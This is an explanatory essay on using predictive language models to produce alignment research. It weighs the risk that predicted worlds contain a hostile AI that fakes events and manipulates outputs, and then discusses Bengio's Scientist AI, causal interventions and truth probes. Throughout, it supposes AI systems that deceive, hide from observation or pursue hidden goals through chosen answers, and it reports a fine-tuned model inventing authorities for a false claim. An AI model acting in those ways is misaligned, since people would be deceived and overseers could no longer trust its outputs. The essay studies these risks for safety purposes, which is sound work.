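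Predicting a plan differs from carrying it out in other ways. The people in the predicted world only have to write the solution down, not survive long enough to use it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on a nuclear war that sets civilization back but leaves enough alignment researchers alive to keep working. On the other hand, a prediction yields only text, so predicting a plan whose main benefit is an international treaty achieves very little.

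*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* also recommends using the broadest sufficient condition. Imagining a plan in detail helps estimate its chances, but each detail included in the condition makes c smaller.

### More than one run

Splitting a project between runs can reduce or increase the risk. Suppose a project has two independent steps and n = 0.99. The post's formulas give the following chances of overall success:

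| Approach | Steps with chances of 90% and 10% | Two steps with chances of 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| Predict both in one run | 89.9% | 1.0% |
| Predict each in its own run | 89.8% | 24.7% |
| Predict the harder step, do the easier one | 81.7% | 0.5% |
| Predict the easier step, do the harder one | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| Do both | 9.0% | 0.01% |

Separate runs are much better when both steps are very improbable, since neither run has to contain both improbable events. But each run adds another chance of manipulation. If ten independent runs each have a 91% chance of being unmanipulated, the chance that all ten are unmanipulated is about 39%.

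The runs may not be independent from the researchers' point of view. Suppose either all of the model's predicted worlds contain a hostile AI or none do, and the researchers give a 91% chance that none do. All ten runs would be safe or unsafe together, so running ten would be no riskier than one. But a hostile AI in a predicted world could hide from the internet, which would leave the model with less evidence of whether it exists and make the runs less correlated. Comparing the runs and taking a majority vote helps only if a single manipulated output wouldn't be catastrophic.

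Separate runs also require a problem that people can divide into parts. If the second step depends on the first one's result, the researchers would have to include that result in the next prompt, which would make a year of research appear to have happened overnight. If that much progress has a probability of 1/10 over a year but 1/10,000 overnight, then with n = 0.99 the chance of an unmanipulated sample would fall from 91% to 1%. Hubinger and colleagues note that the improbability can't build up forever, because the model will eventually infer, correctly, that a predictor like itself wrote the research. They consider that dangerous too, since the model might not expect such a predictor to be aligned.

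A single long run avoids this problem but gives the people in the predicted world more time to build a hostile AI. If the chance of that were 2% a year, a ten-year run would have an 82% chance of ending without one, and a hundred-year run only 13%.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption that a manipulating AI can arrange any observation is the least plausible one. If it would meet the condition with probability f, the formula becomes

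P(no manipulation | condition) = nc / (nc + (1 − n)f)

With n = 0.99 and c = 0.01, the chance that a sample is unmanipulated is 50% if f is 1, 91% if f is 0.1, and 99% if f is 0.01. When f is 0.01, the condition is as improbable in a manipulated world as in an ordinary one, so it is no evidence of manipulation. f could be low because a hostile AI may be unable to guess what researchers will ask for, or may have no interest in predictors.

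A commenter on the post suggested exploiting this by choosing at random among ten equally good conditions, so that the AI could guess the right one at most a tenth of the time. A reply gave an example in which choosing at random is equivalent to using a broader condition. Suppose four events are equally useful, at most one of them can happen, and each has a probability of 1/8. An AI that has to guess which one the researchers picked is right 1/4 of the time, so the condition doubles the odds of manipulation. Conditioning on any one of the four happening, which has a probability of 1/2, also doubles the odds. The commenters agreed that more complicated cases might be different.

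The calculation also has to use the model's own values of n and c, which researchers can easily misjudge. With c = 0.01, for example, the chance of an unmanipulated sample is 91% if the model's n is 0.999, but 8% if it is 0.9. Hubinger and colleagues expect that developers could ask a model for its probabilities of future events, but that getting its probabilities for alternative versions of the present would be much harder. The post leaves open whether anyone could safely test a model's n.

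The formula also omits the other explanations for a strange text. In the example of the alignment headline, true reports came only from a world, with a probability of one in 1,000, where research was far enough ahead. Suppose the model also gives a 1% chance to a world where a hostile AI stages the same announcement, and the headline is just as common there. The results, which are again only illustrative, are:

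| Source of the page | Headline alone | With fiction and prompts ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| True report, no manipulation | 3.6% | 8.9% |
| Report from a manipulated world | 36% | 90.1% |
| Fiction | 20% | – |
| Prompt | 40% | – |
| Text from the future | 0.4% | 1.0% |

Evidence that a text is neither fiction nor a prompt does not distinguish an honest world from a manipulated one, because the hostile AI in this example would produce that evidence too. Making a condition more believable can therefore make the output more dangerous. Here, the chance of a manipulated world rises from 36% to 90%, while the chance of an honest report rises only from 3.6% to 8.9%. If the model treats the condition as doubtful and writes a parody, the output is useless to the researcher but safer than if the model treats it as certain.

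Finally, not every manipulated output would be fatal. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out that even a weak model can try to write what a superintelligence would, but will do it very badly. Hubinger expects the danger to grow as predictors improve. If only one manipulated output in 100 did serious harm, a 50% chance of manipulation would mean a 0.5% chance of harm. The other 99 would probably still be useless as research. Hubinger and colleagues still choose to assume that reading such an output is always fatal, since even a rough guess at what a hostile superintelligence would write could be dangerous.

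They also consider accepting only proofs that a computer can check, which might make a manipulated output safe to use. They object that people don't know how to state most of what they want from an AI in a form a computer could verify, and that any checking system may have flaws, especially if a person reads the output.

### Ways to reduce the risk

Hubinger and colleagues point out that the basic scheme is safe only if the world was already going to be safe. If hostile AIs are likely in the future, predictions of the future will contain them. Most of their proposals try to avoid this dependence by making the predicted world safer than the real one.

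The most direct way is to add a condition that makes advanced AI less likely, such as a solar flare or a disaster that destroys chip factories. This reduces the chance that someone builds a hostile AI later, but it doesn't rule out one that already exists and is faking the reports. The condition also lowers c. Suppose the model assigns a 1% chance that a hostile AI already exists and a 20% chance that someone builds one during the predicted period.

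| Added condition | Chance of a sample without a hostile AI |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Disaster with a probability of 1/10 that cuts the later risk to 2% | 89% |
| Disaster with a probability of 1/100 that cuts the later risk to 2% | 49% |

Both disasters would slow AI equally, but the less likely one increases the risk because it is much stronger evidence that an AI is already faking events. The best condition for this purpose is one that is fairly ordinary under the model's predictions. Shortening the predicted period also reduces the later risk, but it makes a great achievement less likely.

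Another option is to accept AI authors and try to make them trustworthy. The prompt could describe a world whose leading labs cooperate, test their systems thoroughly and use an alignment method that researchers consider promising. News reports of the method's success may make the model more confident in it if the model is unsure whether it works, but if the model is certain that it doesn't, the same reports will suggest a mistake or manipulation. Hubinger and colleagues think this approach depends on already having a very good idea of how to align powerful AI, so they see it mostly as a backup.

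Developers could also train a model only on text from before advanced AI was likely, and use it to predict nothing later than the present. The relevant n would then be the one the model would have given at that earlier time, which should be closer to 1. But the model would be less useful. Talkie, trained on text from before 1931, would probably assign little probability to a hostile AI, but its training data would also contain nothing about computers. Training on all available text and asking only about the past would keep that information, but the condition may then contradict the training data, as a nuclear war in 2020 would.

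A less drastic version removes only the AI-written text, in the hope that the model learns never to predict an AI author. This fails if even a little such text gets through, because the data then contain counterexamples. A hostile AI in the predicted world could also get people to write what it wants. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* suggests removing documents that make a manipulating AI seem likely, but notes that this too would make the model less capable.

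Researchers could also ask the model how to condition it safely. People are more likely to make progress on this narrower question than to fully solve alignment, so the model is less likely to predict an AI author. But the researchers would still have to decide whether to trust the answer, and the experts whose writing the model predicts might conclude that no safe method exists.

The last proposal is to ask for less. Asking for better work than the model can produce makes it more likely to predict an AI author, without improving the work. Hubinger and colleagues suggest testing a series of less and less likely conditions and stopping when the output no longer improves. By this rule, nobody should ask for "a full solution to the AI alignment problem" until a model can write one. GPT-3.5 plainly couldn't, so the stronger prompt could do little more than make its answer look better.

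They expect this approach to work up to the best work any group of people could conceivably do. Beyond that level, a human author is nearly impossible, and even carefully chosen conditions can't make one likely.

### What has changed by late 2026

Capable AI is far more common in December 2026 than it was when researchers proposed these schemes in 2022. Recent training text includes a great deal by and about powerful AI systems, which gives a model more evidence that a hostile one might exist. Hubinger and colleagues warned that uncertainty about other AI labs' work could be enough to make the probability of another powerful AI quite high. This would lower n. But the formula requires an AI that can secretly arrange world events, and the existence of systems that write code and prove theorems is only weak evidence of that, so n could stay close to 1 even if the model treats the existence of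 capable AI as certain.

The effect on c is easier to see. By late 2026, proofs of many open problems and some feats of code-breaking, such as factoring RSA-896, suggest an AI author, as a very strong chess game does. Suppose a model assigns a 1% chance that people will prove a theorem in the next year, and a further 20% chance that an ordinary AI system will. The proof's total probability is 21%, compared with 1% in a world without such systems. With n = 0.99, the chance that a predicted proof comes from an unmanipulated world rises from 50% to 95%.

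Within those unmanipulated worlds, AI systems write about 95% of the proofs. A proof that used to suggest a hidden manipulator now mostly suggests an ordinary AI author. This is less alarming, but the scheme was meant to predict a human author. The researcher could add that people did the work without AI help, but that would return c to 1% and the chance of manipulation to 50%.

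## Supposing a fact instead of observing a text

An improbable condition makes manipulation more likely because a predictor infers what could have caused it. If a researcher could have the model suppose that people had proved a theorem, without inferring how they came to prove it, the supposition would not be evidence of a hostile AI.

### Two kinds of "if"

In 1970, the philosopher Ernest Adams compared two sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy:

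- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Nearly everyone accepts the first sentence. It is about learning that Oswald was innocent, and since somebody certainly killed Kennedy, it must have been someone else. The second sentence is about supposing that Oswald had never fired. It is doubtful unless another assassin was ready to act, because in most versions of that history Kennedy leaves Dallas alive.

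Prompts work like the first sentence because each one conditions on an observation. Given a newspaper page from 1964 with a report that Oswald was innocent, a good predictor will continue with the search for the real killer. A researcher who wanted to read about Kennedy's second term would need to supply a page about it, and the model would probably continue that page as if it came from a novel.

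The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws a related distinction between seeing and intervening. In Pearl's causal models, a rule determines each variable's value from its causes and random noise. Seeing a variable's value changes the probabilities of both its causes and its effects. An intervention, written do(), replaces the variable's rule with a fixed value. This still changes the probabilities of the variable's effects, but not those of its causes.

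Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody has a real solution to AI alignment. If there is one, an announcement follows with a probability of 0.5. If there isn't, somebody announces one anyway with a probability of 0.05. Then

P(solution | announcement) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53%

P(solution | do(announcement)) = 10%

In the second case, something outside the story forces the announcement, as if a news agency had published it because of a coin toss. The announcement is therefore no evidence about whether a solution exists.

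The solution has causes too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI systems do most of the research in the field. The probability of a solution is 40% if they do and 2.5% if they don't, which still gives 10% overall.

| Condition | There is a solution | AI systems do most of the research | There is an announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 9.5% |
| Observe the announcement | 53% | 48% | 100% |
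| Force the announcement | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| Learn that there is a solution | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Force the solution | 100% | 20% | 50% |

Forcing the announcement removes the suspicion that AI systems did the work, but it doesn't make a solution any more likely, so there is no reason to ask. To get a solution, the researcher has to refer to the solution itself, and no prompt can do that.

Referring to the solution itself would also help against a hostile AI. A real solution is harder to fake than an announcement, so learning that one exists is weaker evidence of manipulation than reading an announcement. Forcing the solution to exist gives no evidence of manipulation, however improbable the solution was.

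A forced solution has its own drawback, because nobody in the predicted world did the work that led to it. "There is a solution" also covers many methods. The model can describe one that works only if it already has, in some form, the information needed to identify it, and supposing that a solution exists doesn't provide that information.

Questions about an alternative present need one more step. If the model has learned that nobody has announced a solution, it should already have lowered the probability of one from 10% to 5.5%. Supposing that somebody had made an announcement then leaves that probability at 5.5%.

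### The Scientist AI proposal

Hubinger and colleagues studied how people could safely use a predictor when they have no access to what it has inferred about the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed building a different kind of predictor, called Scientist AI, that people can ask about facts directly. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes it in the most detail.

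The first step in *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, is to rewrite the training data, which they call contextualization. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven results become factual statements. Nearly everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that a certain source said something at a certain time and place. In their example, it is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though it does not. If the internet filled up with pages saying that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to say so too, whereas a model trained on the rewritten pages should mainly learn more about the people who write such things.

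The second step is to explain the records. For every record that someone claimed X, the model, called the Predictor, has to include "X is true" among the possible causes, along with others such as the author's intentions. The Predictor can't directly observe whether X is true, so it has to infer the probability. One fact can explain many records at once, including measurements and claims by people who never met. Explanations that take fewer words or symbols start with a higher probability, and ten extra bits of description lower that probability by a factor of about a thousand.

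The trained Predictor takes a statement, with or without a condition, and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, and the output is 0.05. An ordinary language model instead assigns probabilities to the words that might come next.

With this system, "a news agency reported that researchers have solved alignment" and "researchers have solved alignment" are different conditions. Given the first condition and the numbers in the example above, the Predictor should return a probability of 53% for the second statement. A base model might make the same inference, but its user would have to guess the probability from the model's continuations. The user of a Scientist AI could read the probability directly, or use the second statement as the condition instead.

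A separate generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true rather than writing textbooks itself. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to proof systems in which a trustworthy checker can use advice from an untrusted source. This division of work suggests that researchers could look for a solution to alignment by having any model write a thousand proposals and using the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to work in the real world. They wouldn't have to suppose an improbable world.

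They could still ask for text in principle. Bengio and colleagues point out that asking for the probability that a text continues with a given word recovers a language model's predictions. But what alignment researchers would write is a question about the behavior of agents, and Fornasiere and colleagues suggest keeping users of a public version from asking such questions. Their example is a user who asks what an expert chemist in the user's position would do to make LSD.

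The 2026 paper uses Pearl's interventions mainly for the Predictor's own published answers. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of success if nobody publishes a forecast. If the Predictor publishes a forecast of q, the chance becomes 0.2 + 0.6q, because favorable forecasts attract funding. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is 50%, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The Predictor has to treat the published 50% as a cause of the later funding, not as evidence that the project was already promising. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that such an intervention change only predictions about the future, never those about the past. One can also ask the Predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer, an idea that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* takes partly from Hubinger and colleagues.

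### Fixing a language model's internal states

A researcher could also try to suppose a fact inside an existing language model by finding the internal activity that represents it and setting that activity to a chosen value. The experiments that changed a model's verb tense, or turned a reward into a penalty, did this on a small scale. In a Scientist AI, a sentence names each fact in advance and training is supposed to give the sentence its meaning. Researchers working with a language model instead have to look for the activity that represents the fact after training and check that they have found the right thing.

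Models do seem to represent truth in general. *Social Priors* (2026) tested a "truth direction" in the activity of 15 models on 200 statements not used to find it. The median AUROC was 0.96. But at a threshold that passed only 1% of false statements, the test passed only half of the true ones for the typical model. If ten of a thousand proposals would work, such a test would pass about five of them, along with about ten that wouldn't. It would probably do worse in practice, because these tests use statements that people already know to be true or false.

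Even if the researcher finds the right activity, setting it is an intervention on the network, which may not amount to an intervention in the world the network describes. Later layers could treat the new value as evidence and revise their estimates of its causes. To test for this using the example in the table above, the researcher could set the activity for "there is a solution" and then check the probability the model assigns to AI systems doing most of the research. If that probability rises from 20% towards 80%, the model has treated the solution as an observed fact, whereas if it stays at 20%, the model has treated the solution as a supposition.

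When researchers implant a belief in a model by fine-tuning, the model seems to revise related facts to fit, as people do when they learn something surprising. When Sutradhar and Roger gave their fine-tuned model a false claim, it invented authorities to support the claim and dismissed the true account as outdated. However, its training documents presented false claims as established knowledge, so the model may only have been imitating their style.

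### Whether training can pin down the facts

The Scientist AI proposal depends on the model learning that "X is true" means X is true, rather than that well-informed people would say X. The two meanings agree on nearly everything in the training data and differ only where well-informed people are wrong. Later measurements distinguish them in the case of Ptolemy's astronomy, but no such measurements exist yet for a question about how to align a superintelligence.

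Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to settle on a statement's intended meaning because that meaning has to be consistent with how the statement relates to its paraphrases, its translations, the statements that contradict it, and measurements. A hidden second meaning would have to explain all of this as well as the intended one does, and would take longer to describe. They present this as an assumption and suggest testing it, for example by asking about the same claim once as a fact and once as something a person said.

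*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) offers some evidence on whether prediction favors the truth. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would assign the correct solution a probability of 50%.

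When the errors were random, the experiment's largest model, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59%, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When all the errors followed one false rule, the largest model gave the correct solution 49%. In a further test with models of up to three billion parameters, the correct solution's share fell from about 55% to 43% when the models could learn which wrong answer to expect. Consistency doesn't explain everything, because the correct solution still got 56% with another false rule.

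These results suggest that a predictor filters out scattered mistakes better than shared ones. Krestnikov's models lacked the labeled sources and direct measurements that a Scientist AI would have. A false rule of arithmetic would conflict with the output of every calculator program in a Scientist AI's data, but a popular, wrong theory of alignment might not conflict with anything in it.

The system may also have knowledge it can't express. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that it might withhold knowledge but would not lie, so people could trust a confident answer. The 2026 paper is more cautious and acknowledges that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is only partly solved. LawZero has not yet specified a full algorithm for rewriting the data.

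### Far-off worlds

A predictor that can refer to facts still has to work out what would follow from them. In the announcement example, there are plenty of data on how often people announce solutions that don't work but none on how often they announce real ones, so the figure of 0.5 has to come from analogies with other discoveries. Observing the announcement should raise the probability of a solution to only 18% if the true figure is 0.1, but to 67% if it is 0.9.

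Bengio and colleagues require that whatever governs a future event has also governed past events. This works well for rain in Montreal because the physics stays the same. For Jermyn's two-thousand-year ban on AI research, a model could combine what it has learned about laws, religions and institutions, but no institution in its data has enforced a ban on computing for even a century. An honest Predictor should give uncertain answers to such questions. Those answers would be safer than confident inventions, but they wouldn't make a very useful textbook.

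Some suppositions contradict the data. If the records show no nuclear war in 2020, such a war has a probability of zero, and conditioning on it means dividing by zero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that training then can't penalize any answer, so a hidden goal could influence which answer the model gives. The paper recommends asking questions that are consistent with the data and having a second copy of the system check whether an answer could do harm.

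An intervention avoids the division because it sets the event instead of searching for worlds in which it happened. But the model must then set aside every record the war would have changed, while keeping what those records reveal about the time before the war. The 2026 paper requires interventions only on published predictions and leaves their full mathematical treatment for later. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating even the counterfactual questions they use in training is an open problem.

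The proposal's guarantees are also weakest for rare questions. Bengio and colleagues show that, if training converges as they assume, unjustified confidence becomes rare *on average* over the questions people ask. If one question in a million concerns a world where the alignment problem has been solved, the Predictor could be wrong about all of them and still have an error rate of one in a million. Training a base model to minimize average loss has the same weakness.

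The 2025 paper has a partial answer to this. The system can generate its own practice questions from its model of the world, so developers could train it on as many rare situations as their computers can handle. This training would bring its answers closer to what the data and its starting assumptions imply, but couldn't correct those assumptions in situations the data don't cover.

The 2026 paper's main safety theorem doesn't cover such mistakes. It bounds the chance that training produces a Predictor that causes harm through many coordinated errors, as a system with a hidden goal might. The paper excludes honest mistakes due to a lack of data and focuses on harms that a single wrong answer is unlikely to cause. But one honest mistake could be enough to cause harm if the Predictor wrongly predicted that an alignment method would work and people built a powerful AI as a result.
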